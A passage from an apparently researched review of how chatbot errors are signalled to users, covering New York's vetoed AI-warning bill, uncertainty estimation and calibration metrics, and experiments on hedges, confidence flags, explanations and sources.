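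Two of the lawmakers it defamed, Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assembly Member Clyde Vanel, led the legislature's committees on internet and technology. The following month, they introduced a bill on AI warnings. It passed the Senate in 2024 but not the Assembly, and the sponsors reintroduced it in 2025 as S934 and A3411. Byte Back's *Analyzing New York's Generative AI Warnings Bill* (2025) records that the Senate approved an early version by 60 votes to 1. The final version passed the Assembly in January 2026 and the Senate on 9 March.

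The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) would have required anyone who owned, licensed or operated a generative AI system to display a clear and conspicuous notice on the system's user interface that its outputs may be inaccurate. The penalty would have been up to $1,000 for each user who did not get the notice, and the law would have taken effect after 90 days.

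Earlier drafts of the bill required a warning that outputs might be "inaccurate and/or inappropriate", in a form designed to "consistently apprise" users. The sponsors dropped both phrases, but the possible penalties grew. Byte Back describes the early penalty as $25 per user or $100,000, whichever was less, though *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026) gives it as $25,000. On Byte Back's account, a company that failed to notify a million users would have risked $100,000 under the early version and up to $1 billion under the final one.

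The sponsors of a bill to add AI disclaimers wanted every chatbot user to know that chatbots could be wrong. Vanel's office looked at eight common chatbots in 2024 and found that only half warned users consistently, according to City & State's *Bill to add AI disclaimers appears ready to pass this session* (2024). Warnings were still inconsistent in late 2026, when ChatGPT displayed a notice but Grok's warning was in its terms of service, where few people would see it. Vanel, who supports the technology, said he wanted developers to build smarter systems and "people to understand that they're not perfect". Gonzalez wanted companies like Meta to be held accountable for their part in spreading misinformation. The bill put no limits on what a model could do or say. It left the wording and placement of the notice to companies, which Vanel regarded as flexibility.

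The industry's main legal objection was that the bill would force companies to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. CCIA argued that courts allow compulsory warning labels only when the science behind them is beyond dispute, as with cigarettes. It also said it was unclear what "conspicuously" required, especially for voice systems. Some of the wording it criticized was no longer in the bill. The Business Council, in *S934-A (Gonzalez) / A3411-B (Vanel)*, objected that accuracy means little for an image generator or a creative-writing tool. It also objected that the bill covered software used only inside a company and that the penalties applied even if nobody was harmed.

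The cigarette comparison is weak because hardly anyone disputes that chatbots make mistakes. Meta spokesman Kevin McAlister had said that all generative AI systems sometimes return unintended responses. The sponsors could also point to a New York law that makes sellers disclose when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price. Troutman Pepper Locke notes that a federal district court upheld the law and that the case is on appeal. The objection about creative tools is more serious, because it doesn't make sense to call a fantasy landscape inaccurate and the bill had no exception for one.

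Hochul vetoed the bill on 20 November 2026, largely on this ground. Campbell (2026) reports in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* that she said she supported "thoughtful, smart guardrails on AI". But she called the bill "inflexible" and "one-size-fits-all" because it covered every generative system regardless of context, including artistic and expressive work that nobody would take as fact. She wrote that this could raise "constitutional and pragmatic challenges". Trade groups whose members include OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against the bill, and Netflix and the Motion Picture Association had also lobbied her on it. Four days later she signed a five-year ban on toys powered by AI chatbots, so she was not opposed to all AI regulation.

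Vanel hopes to negotiate a compromise in 2027. "If we're disagreeing on the how, I can talk to the governor about that," he told Campbell. A bill limited to systems that answer factual questions would address the governor's stated objection about art, but not the American Fintech Council's objection that consumers can't tell when to be careful if everything carries a notice.

The bill probably wouldn't have prevented the incident behind it, either. McAlister's defence in 2024 was that Meta already told users, within the chatbot's features, that its outputs might be inaccurate. If so, the notice was there when the chatbot invented the scandals. A warning may lead a reader to doubt such a story, but it doesn't stop the chatbot from writing it, and the person defamed may never see the conversation.

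### Warnings and responsibility

A warning can matter even if it changes no user's decision, because it may affect who takes the blame for a mistake. McAlister's reply is an example from outside court. It treated the chatbot's wrong answer as something the company had warned people could happen. Reis takes the frequency of disclaimers and referrals in medical answers as a sign that developers know they could be liable. The paper also warns that inconsistent disclaimers may expose developers and users to legal risk, and that the law is still unclear about who is responsible when AI advice harms a patient. Doctors remain liable for their patients' outcomes whether or not they consulted an AI.

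Critics object to companies and governments treating the notice as a substitute for getting the answers right. In 2024, New York City's chatbot for businesses carried a notice that it might "occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased" information and that its answers were not legal advice. Fortune (2024) reported that the chatbot kept giving false guidance, including that an employer may fire a worker who complains of sexual harassment. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, accused the city of releasing unproven software without oversight. An employer who acted on that answer about harassment complaints would have broken the law, and the fired worker would never have seen the disclaimer.

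Defenders of disclaimers don't claim that disclaimers are enough. Reis calls a generic disclaimer or referral the minimum standard for medical answers, and Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers because even an accurate model is no substitute for a doctor. A3411 penalised companies for a missing notice, whether or not their answers were right, but did not address whether displaying one would protect a company sued over a false answer.

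Gonzalez has also sponsored a bill, S7263, that deals with liability directly. She argues in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (2026) that people should have a right to seek damages when a chatbot poses as a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional. The bill also requires a prominent notice that the user is dealing with an AI, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*. The threat of damages would give a company a reason to change its chatbot's answers, whereas under A3411 it could have met its whole obligation with one line of text, however often the chatbot was wrong.

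## Marking a particular answer as uncertain

A confidence flag can help a user decide which answers to check because, unlike a general warning, it varies from one answer to the next. How much it helps depends on how well the system can estimate its chance of being wrong and on what people do when they see the estimate.

### Three ways to estimate the chance of error

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before adding each token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software can record the probability of each token the model chose and treat a low one as a sign of doubt. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) scored the words in answers to medical questions this way. If a word consists of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the method averages their logarithms, which gives the word a probability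 of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.4.

These probabilities describe the wording, which can be uncertain even when the facts are not. A model might give "15 May" and "May 15" a probability of about a half each, even if the date itself is not in doubt. One remedy is to limit the choices. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, gave models multiple-choice questions and compared only the probabilities of the letters A to D. For open questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability of "true". But commercial services usually hide token probabilities, according to Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*

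A simpler method is to ask the model for its confidence, either as a number from 0 to 100 or in words such as "probably". This works with any model and takes almost no extra computation. However, the model generates its stated confidence like any other text, so it may have little to do with how often the model is right. Confidence expressed in words is also hard to score. Tao and colleagues trained a small program on crowdworkers' ratings to turn hedges into numbers, but they point out that 30% and 70% are both reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple".

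Repeated answers offer another source of evidence. Suppose the homeowner's question goes to the chatbot ten times, and it answers 15 May seven times, 4 May twice and 1 June once. Software can group the answers by meaning, so that "15 May" and "the fifteenth of May" count as the same, and compute the entropy of the groups:

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80.

Ten matching answers would score 0 and ten different ones about 2.30, so a score of 0.80 suggests moderate uncertainty. The drawback is that the system must generate ten answers for every one the user sees.

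All of these methods can miss a mistake that the model has learned thoroughly. If many pages in its training data gave last year's deadline, the wrong date may have a high probability, come with a high confidence score and appear in all ten answers.

### How accurate the estimates are

The usual measure of how far a system falls short of perfect calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence and find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of answers that are right. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

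ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ ÷ *n*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where *n*ₘ is the number of answers in group *m* and *n* is the total number of answers.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers. It states 90% confidence for 60 of them and gets 45 (75%) right. It states 60% confidence for the other 40 and gets 22 (55%) right. The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, so stated confidence and accuracy differ by 11 percentage points on average.

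A system can be perfectly calibrated without helping users tell which of its answers are wrong. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a system that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Its calibration error is zero, but users see the same number on every answer, so they learn only the overall error rate. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a system scores 1 if all its right answers have higher confidence than all its wrong ones.

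Tao and colleagues tested models on SimpleQA, a set of short but difficult factual questions. Each cell below gives the calibration error (lower is better), then the AUROC (higher is better).

| | Ordinary wording | Told to hedge when unsure | Stated number | Repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 / 0.50 | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.43 / 0.72 | not tested |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.48 / 0.76 | 0.34 / 0.81 | 0.29 / 0.81 | 0.26 / 0.73 |
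| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 / 0.62 | 0.20 / 0.82 | 0.49 / 0.49 | not tested |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.30 / 0.51 | 0.19 / 0.70 | 0.46 / 0.53 | 0.30 / 0.75 |

GPT-5's ordinary wording didn't help readers tell its right answers from its wrong ones. An instruction to hedge made a large difference to Claude Sonnet 4 and almost none to GPT-5. Asking for a numerical confidence rating worked fairly well for GPT-5 but no better than guessing for Claude Sonnet 4. A designer therefore can't assume a method that works on one model will work on another.

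The calibration errors are large partly because the questions are hard. GPT-5-mini got only about 20% of them right, so it would have had to sound very doubtful to be well calibrated. On an easier set, where it got nearly 60% right, its calibration error with repeated answers was 0.13. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may do better.

Yona and colleagues reviewed published results on factual questions and found that AUROC mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets 25% of questions wrong. To cut its errors to 5% by declining to answer when its confidence was low, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its right answers. On 100 questions, it would withhold 39 right answers to avoid about 20 wrong ones. Even with an AUROC of 0.85, it would lose about 28% of its right answers.

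Yona and colleagues therefore favour giving the doubtful answer with a hedge that reflects whether the model would give the same answer if asked again. This is easier to establish than whether the answer is true. But the homeowner wants to know when the appeal is due, and by this standard a model that gives the same wrong date every time should state it with confidence. Yona and colleagues accept this, and call such errors "honest mistakes" that only better knowledge can fix.

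### When errors become rare

Suppose a detector flags 80% of a model's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers from models of different accuracy.

| Answers that are wrong | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Flagged answers that are wrong | Unflagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 200 | 75 | 73% | 6.9% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% | 1.2% |
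| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7.5% | 0.2% |

The detector is equally good in every row. But as the model improves, there are fewer wrong answers to catch and more right answers to flag by mistake, so most flags become false alarms. In the earlier formula for odds, a flag from this detector multiplies the odds of an error by 8 (80% ÷ 10%), so if those odds start very low, they are still low after a flag. For 30% of flagged answers to still be wrong when only 1% of all answers are, the detector would have to flag fewer than 2% of right answers.

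Few detectors are even this good. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal curves with the same spread, this detector has an AUROC of about 0.93. The average was 0.79 in one set of tests that Yona and colleagues cite. At 0.79, a detector that caught 80% of wrong answers would also flag about 38% of right ones. Only about 10% of flagged answers would then be wrong for the model that gets 5% of its answers wrong, and about 2% for the model that gets 1% wrong.

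Better models may not bring better error detection. Yona and colleagues argue that most gains in factual accuracy have come from models encoding more facts, and few from better detection of which facts they lack. If so, errors will become rarer faster than detectors improve, and a growing share of flagged answers will be correct.

Flagged answers can be worth checking even when most of them are right. With the most accurate model in the table, a flagged answer is more than 30 times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one. Suppose a check takes three minutes and catches nine errors in ten. Checking a flagged answer is then worthwhile if an error would waste more than about 45 minutes. For an unflagged answer, the threshold is about 25 hours. The homeowner should therefore check a flagged deadline. But a user who rejects every flagged answer loses 99 right answers to avoid 8 wrong ones, and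 a user who keeps finding that flagged answers are right may stop checking them.

### "I'm not sure, but"

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond to hedges. The experiment gave 404 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Half of the answers were wrong. For two groups, half of the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or in impersonal wording ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). Participants could consult any other source.

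| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and made people more accurate. Overreliance fell from 67% to 52%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance, though the two wordings did not differ significantly in their effects on agreement or accuracy. People who had no AI did best, because this AI was no more accurate than random guessing.

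Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. The hedges therefore worked by making people more cautious, which helps when half of the answers are wrong. People seem to have become more cautious about unhedged answers too. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people in the first-person group were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. They were also less willing to use the system in future (2.91 against 3.25 on a five-point scale).

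The effect of impersonal hedges was more confined to the answers that carried them. When the AI was wrong, people in that group were right 48.0% of the time if it hedged and 32.8% if it did not. When the AI was right, a hedge reduced their accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1%. By these figures, an impersonal hedge improves accuracy only if more than about 43% of the answers that carry it are wrong. For first-person hedges, the threshold is about 31%. With a model that is wrong 5% of the time, the share of wrong answers among those flagged by the detector in the earlier example is just below 31%. With a model that is wrong 1% of the time, it is far below that.

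This is a rough calculation from an exploratory analysis, and it counts every mistake equally, although in medicine following a wrong answer may do far more harm than rejecting a right one. Hedges also led some people to do their own internet searches. People in the first-person group said they had done so for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. Searching is a better response to a hedge than rejecting the answer, because a search can show that the hedged answer is right.

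### Matching the words to the evidence

Steyvers and colleagues asked whether hedges would help more if they followed the model's own probabilities. Their 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o with an explanation. Without seeing the model's probabilities, they estimated the chance that each answer was right. With ordinary explanations, participants overestimated the models' accuracy, and their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' probabilities did. Longer explanations made participants more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

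In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues opened the explanations with different levels of confidence, which their university reports as "I am not sure the answer is A", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure" (UC Irvine, 2025). People's estimates rose and fell with the confidence of the wording. When the researchers considered only cases where the wording matched the model's probability, the estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

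This is the best evidence here that a flag can inform people instead of just making them warier, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers chose questions so that low and high probabilities were about equally common, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. An accurate chatbot would give far fewer low-confidence answers, and a larger share of them would be false alarms.

Equally confident wording can also be less reliable in one language than in another. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had three models answer 7,494 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin and express their confidence in words. When GPT-4o, the most accurate of the three, used strong wording such as "It's definitely", it was wrong 15% of the time on average, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. It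 expressed doubt in 59% of its Japanese answers and used strong wording in 80% of its Mandarin answers.

Japanese speakers see more hedges in AI answers than English speakers do, but the extra hedges may not protect them from relying too much on the AI. Rathi and colleagues showed bilingual people the opening words of answers to difficult geography questions and asked whether they would rely on the AI or look the answer up. People relied on strongly worded answers 79% of the time in Japanese and 66% in English. They were also more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese, perhaps because "I think" is so common in Japanese that it is a weak sign of doubt.

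Rathi and colleagues estimate the risk that people rely on a wrong answer by multiplying how often they rely on strong wording by the share of strongly worded answers that are wrong. For GPT-4o, the risk is 11.7% in Japanese and 7.5% in English. The estimate assumes that people rely on strongly worded answers equally often whether the answers are right or wrong. This had to be true in the experiment, where people saw only the opening words, but a full answer might give them other reasons for doubt. The difference between the languages still shows that translating a hedge is not enough to preserve its effect.

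### Scores for words and steps

A single score for a long answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. The homeowner might see "70% confident" without learning whether the doubt concerns the 45-day rule or the date of mailing. More detailed scores could identify the doubtful part, but Villavicencio and colleagues found that they had unwelcome effects.

In one study, 192 people, nearly all of them university graduates, received eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no scores, and another saw a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the reasoning with a score for each step, and a fourth saw red shading on the words with the lowest probabilities. Everyone could open links or search the web.

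Shading the words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose by about six percentage points whether the AI was right (from 82.7% to 88.6%) or wrong (from 51.7% to 57.3%). Like the imaginary persuasive device, the shading made users easier to convince without helping them spot errors. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level scores reassure people about particular parts of an answer. If only a few words are shaded, readers may assume that the rest is reliable.

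Bo and colleagues also highlighted low-probability words, but their highlights had the opposite effect, making people less likely to follow both helpful and unhelpful advice. Those participants answered a question before seeing the advice, so they may have compared it with their own answer. The two experiments give little reason to expect word highlights to help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

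The scores for each step didn't measurably change agreement, but people who saw them checked less. They opened links for 31.8% of the answers, compared with 55.7% in the group without scores, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They also reported relying more on the AI. Some seem to have treated the diagram as a substitute for outside evidence. One participant saw no need to verify because the tool had summarised "all key information".

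The earlier example of checking only flagged answers showed that fewer checks are not always worse. People who saw step scores searched after about 34% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones, while the group without scores showed no significant difference between the two. This suggests that the scores helped people decide when to search. However, people's accuracy did not differ significantly across the four groups, ranging from 61.7% to 65.7%.

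The experiment can't show that the level of detail was responsible, because the displays differed in other ways. The word scores came from token probabilities, while the model generated the other scores as text. The step scores also came with an interactive diagram of arguments for and against the answer, which might have reduced checking even without the scores. The researchers also didn't test whether the scores were accurate, so more accurate scores might have had better effects.

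### What people take "confidence" to mean

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied how ordinary users understand and respond to flags. They interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29, surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly, and ran an experiment with 5,151 such adults.

In one interview study, all the participants wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a confidence score measured. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as a measure of how closely the answer followed its source. One thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the interview.

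These readings lead to different decisions. If "85% confident" is the chance of being right, about one such answer in seven is wrong, and a homeowner with a deadline at stake should call the county. If it means the system has verified the answer, the call seems unnecessary. Another interviewee used confidence more helpfully, to decide "how much research I should put in myself".

In the survey, 94.7% of people said they sometimes but not always checked chatbot answers. They most often looked for more information online or reviewed the chatbot's sources. One of the least common checks was asking the chatbot how confident it was. But many thought it important to know when a chatbot was not confident, especially about health (79%), legal matters (77%) and money (72%).

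In the experiment, each person saw a screenshot of one question and its answer, which was either right or wrong. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some screenshots had no flag. Others had a high- or low-confidence label, a more prominent bubble with the same information, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons alone, or source icons with confident or doubtful wording. Warren and colleagues assigned both high and low confidence to right and wrong answers so they could separate the effect of the flag from that of the answer.

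People rated high-confidence answers 3.77 for accuracy on a five-point scale and low-confidence answers 3.62. The difference is small, though statistically reliable in such a large sample. Even with a low-confidence flag, people on average rated the answer as closer to accurate than inaccurate. They rated right answers 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, about the same difference as between high- and low-confidence answers. The wrong answers included advice to water a snake plant every day and a starting dose five times too high.

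The type of flag made no clear difference to how accurate people thought the answers were. People trusted answers with a label slightly more than those with a percentage, although most interviewees had preferred percentages because they were more exact. Participants rated medical answers as less accurate than answers on other topics. Warren and colleagues say confidence flags seemed less effective on medical questions, but in their tests the effect of high versus low confidence on perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between topics.

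The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right and asked about trust again. Trust rose by an average of 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. It fell most after a wrong answer marked as high confidence. This may be partly because high-confidence flags had made people more favourable to begin with, so their trust started higher. In the interviews, one person who was asked to imagine a confident error said they "would probably not use AI again".

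Warren and colleagues measured only perceptions. Participants saw one screenshot each and didn't have to act on an answer or check it. A flag that barely changes a rating could still lead someone to call the county, and a user who saw flags for months could learn how informative they were. The experiment gives good evidence that flags hardly change people's first impressions, but it can't show whether they reduce overreliance.

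### Showing a doubt that users can act on

Warren and colleagues suggest that flags should err on the side of low confidence, because people seem to mind a confident error more than a needless hedge. This would protect trust in the system but produce more false alarms. If a chatbot hedged most of its answers, the flags would amount to little more than a general warning. A better reason to flag an answer as low-confidence is that an error would have serious consequences. As the formula for when to check implies, a company could reasonably accept many false alarms on drug doses but very few on film dates.

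A high score can lead users to think they don't need to search further, whereas a low score can prompt a search, as some of Kim and colleagues' participants reported. Warren and colleagues recommend explaining what a score represents and what it is based on. "About one in seven answers like this is wrong" would be harder to mistake for a completed check than "85% confident", but a company could honestly say it only after testing the system on similar questions. Developers can also train models to state confidence more accurately, but that wouldn't make the scores easier to understand.

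Flags may be more useful if they lead to a specific check. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 people read long AI-written texts and mark what seemed doubtful. Participants had trouble deciding where a doubtful part began and ended. Some doubted a single date, while others doubted a whole passage or noticed that two sentences conflicted. The researchers then built a tool that picks out the parts of an answer most in need of checking, ranks them, explains why each may be unreliable and suggests what to do next.

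Eighteen people checked AI-written text with limited time or effort, using both this tool and an ordinary display of confidence. With the tool, they checked more efficiently, chose better what to check, and found the work less demanding. The study was small, and it can't show whether people would use the tool unprompted, because Mei and colleagues had asked participants to check the text. But the approach addresses a weakness of bare scores, which leave users to work out what to check and how. For the homeowner, "70% confident" would become "Check the mailing date on your notice, because the deadline depends on it."

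## Showing the reasons behind an answer

Reasons give a user something specific to check, as the mailing date did for the homeowner. Designers have long hoped that explanations, meaning any supporting details given with an answer, would help people catch wrong answers. Sceptics predict that explanations will mostly persuade people to accept the answer. A language model can write fluent support for a wrong answer about as easily as for a right one, and people who can't judge that support may find it reassuring.

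The two predictions differ for wrong answers. If reasons help people notice errors, people should accept wrong answers less often when reasons are shown, but if reasons simply make answers more persuasive, people should accept both right and wrong answers more often.

### Explanations and sources compared

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 308 people. Participants answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, and saw a fictional AI system's response to each question. The response was right or wrong, came with or without a paragraph of explanation, and came with or without three clickable sources. Every participant saw each of the eight combinations once.

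ChatGPT wrote the explanations, and the sources came from Perplexity, an AI search engine. The researchers first tested their questions on 50 people and kept 12 that fewer than half got right, such as whether more people have been to the surface of the Moon or the bottom of the Mariana Trench (the answer is the trench). Participants could open the sources, but the researchers asked them not to search the web.

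| | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Wrote a follow-up question after a right answer | 71.4% | 28.2% | 34.4% | 12.7% |
| Wrote a follow-up question after a wrong answer | 65.3% | 27.6% | 47.1% | 25.6% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed more with the wrong ones than the right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people guess wrong. Adding explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by 4.6 points. The 4.6-point rise could be chance, but explanations also raised agreement with wrong answers that had sources, from 68.2% to 76.9%. Averaged over answers with and without sources, explanations raised agreement by about 9 points when the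 AI was right and 7 when it was wrong, which is close to the effect of the imaginary persuasive device.

When a response had an explanation but no sources, people could hardly tell good support from bad. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well it justified its answer at 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Explanations also reduced the share of people who wanted to ask Theta something after a wrong answer, from 65.3% to 27.6%. Only 14.5% of a sample of the questions expressed doubt or disagreement, and many others asked for an explanation or a source, so the drop doesn't mean that explanations prevented that many objections.

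Sources alone had a better effect, cutting agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and raising agreement with right ones by 6. With half of Theta's answers wrong, people got 52.6% of the questions right with sources only, 51.5% with both sources and explanations, 47.7% with explanations only and 44.5% with neither. This ranking depends on how accurate the AI is. If people's rates of agreement with right and wrong answers stayed the same, explanations alone would beat sources alone once the AI was right more than about 75% of the time, and sources and explanations together would do so above about 57%.

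Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source, while 45 clicked on at least one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened a source, 24.2% if they had sources but didn't open any, and 19.5% if they had no sources. People who click may be more careful, so the gap may overstate the effect of clicking. Links also influenced people who didn't open them. One participant called their absence "a red flag". This influence could do harm if the links were bad, but Kim and colleagues used real, relevant pages, most of which seemed accurate.

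### An answer that refutes itself

One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The wrong response said yes, and its explanation put Brazil's population at over 213 million and the continent's at around 430 million. Two thirds of 430 million is about 287 million, so even a reader who knows nothing about Brazil can see that the answer doesn't follow from the explanation. One participant wrote back, "213 isn't two thirds of 430."

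The division shows that the "yes" and the figures can't both be right. It doesn't show which is wrong, and for that the reader needs a source. (Here the figures were about right. The explanation for the correct answer used nearly the same ones.)

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this. In another, ChatGPT wrote that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, but gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, 83.3% when it was consistent, and about 73% when there was no explanation. Contradictions therefore seem to cancel the persuasive effect of an explanation, but they may not make people more likely to reject a wrong answer than if they had seen no explanation. The researchers found the contradictions in ChatGPT's text rather than planning them, so those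 three questions may have been easier to doubt for other reasons.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer, and that it helps more the easier it makes verification. The paper compares useful explanations to the solutions of certain mathematical puzzles, which take very long to find but very little time to check. The Brazil explanation is useful for the same reason, because it gives the two populations and lets the reader test the claim with one division, whereas a bare "yes" would leave the reader to look up both figures.

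The mazes in Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiments fit this account well, although following a path can only confirm that there is a way out. A path that runs into a wall doesn't show that there is none. Fok and Weld also imagine a maze with three exits, where the user wants to know which is nearest. They predict that showing a path to the recommended exit would not help, because the user couldn't compare it with paths to the other two. The AI would have to show the shortest path to each exit.

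Readers can easily mistake a consistent explanation for a verified one. Another wrong response in the Kim experiment was that gorillas have twice as many hairs per square inch as humans, with 3,000 to 4,000 for gorillas and 1,000 to 2,000 for humans. A reader who checks the arithmetic will find it roughly right, but the two species have similar hair density. The reader couldn't check the original claim, and couldn't check the figures given to support it either.

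Fok and Weld list 29 decision tasks from earlier studies. In five, the explanation allowed people to verify the answer, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it also happened when people saw the AI's answers and confidence scores without explanations. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification, and knowing which ones had helped could have influenced their decisions.

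Verification also helps only so much, because a user who knows that an answer is wrong still has to find the right one. In another of their examples, an AI names the object in a picture correctly only 10% of the time, but users can always tell when it is wrong. Someone who would get 80% right alone gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% right with the AI, and someone who would get 50% right alone gets 55%.

### How the account fares in other experiments

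Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people, in five groups of 16, to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Some participants saw explanations from GPT-3.5, which is now very old. These explanations gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims. Some participants saw ten passages from Wikipedia, either instead of the explanations or alongside them.

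| | No help | Passages | Explanation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the explanation was right | 61% | 79% | 87% | 87% |
| Correct when the explanation was wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% | 43% |

(For the groups that saw no explanation, the rows refer to the same claims.) Overall, people were about as accurate with explanations (74%) as with passages (73%), and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. The explanations helped them decide faster but did not make it faster to verify a decision. Participants would have been slightly more accurate if they had accepted every verdict, and they spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. They often said that the explanation was convincing or that they knew nothing about the subject.

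When people did overrule a wrong explanation, their most common reason was that it contradicted itself (40.7%). One claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. In its explanation, ChatGPT called the claim false, then wrote that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. One participant wrote, "The explanation sounds like it's actually agreeing with the claim." As with the Brazil figures, a reader could catch this error without looking anything up.

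Explanations can raise people's confidence without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw its explanation. Accuracy rose when the AI's answer appeared and levelled off after that, while confidence rose only with the explanation. People may be reluctant to reconsider an answer they have just settled on, so an earlier explanation might have helped more.

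Explanations seem less harmful when people have the evidence in front of them. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which 208 people saw an AI's verdict on each of eight claims, with two evidence documents that opened in the same window. They chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. The group shown an explanation of the verdict used wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time, compared with 32.1% for the group shown an explanation of the AI's uncertainty and 35.5% for the group shown neither. These differences could be due to chance.

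Only 55% to 57% of people in the groups with explanations opened every document, compared with 83% of those without an explanation. Even so, they looked at far more of the evidence than Kim's participants did. The evidence was one click away rather than on another website, and the researchers had told people that it was reasonably reliable. The researchers had also described the task as deciding whether an assessment was ready for release, which encourages care. The result fits Fok and Weld's argument. People could verify the verdict from the documents, so the explanations could add little, although some participants used them to see where the AI had misread the evidence.

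The kind of mistake in the reasoning also matters. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people one AI judgement, with step-by-step reasoning, about whether the behaviour in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable. The researchers had often inserted an error into the reasoning, and they asked each person whether it contained a factual or logical error.

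| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |

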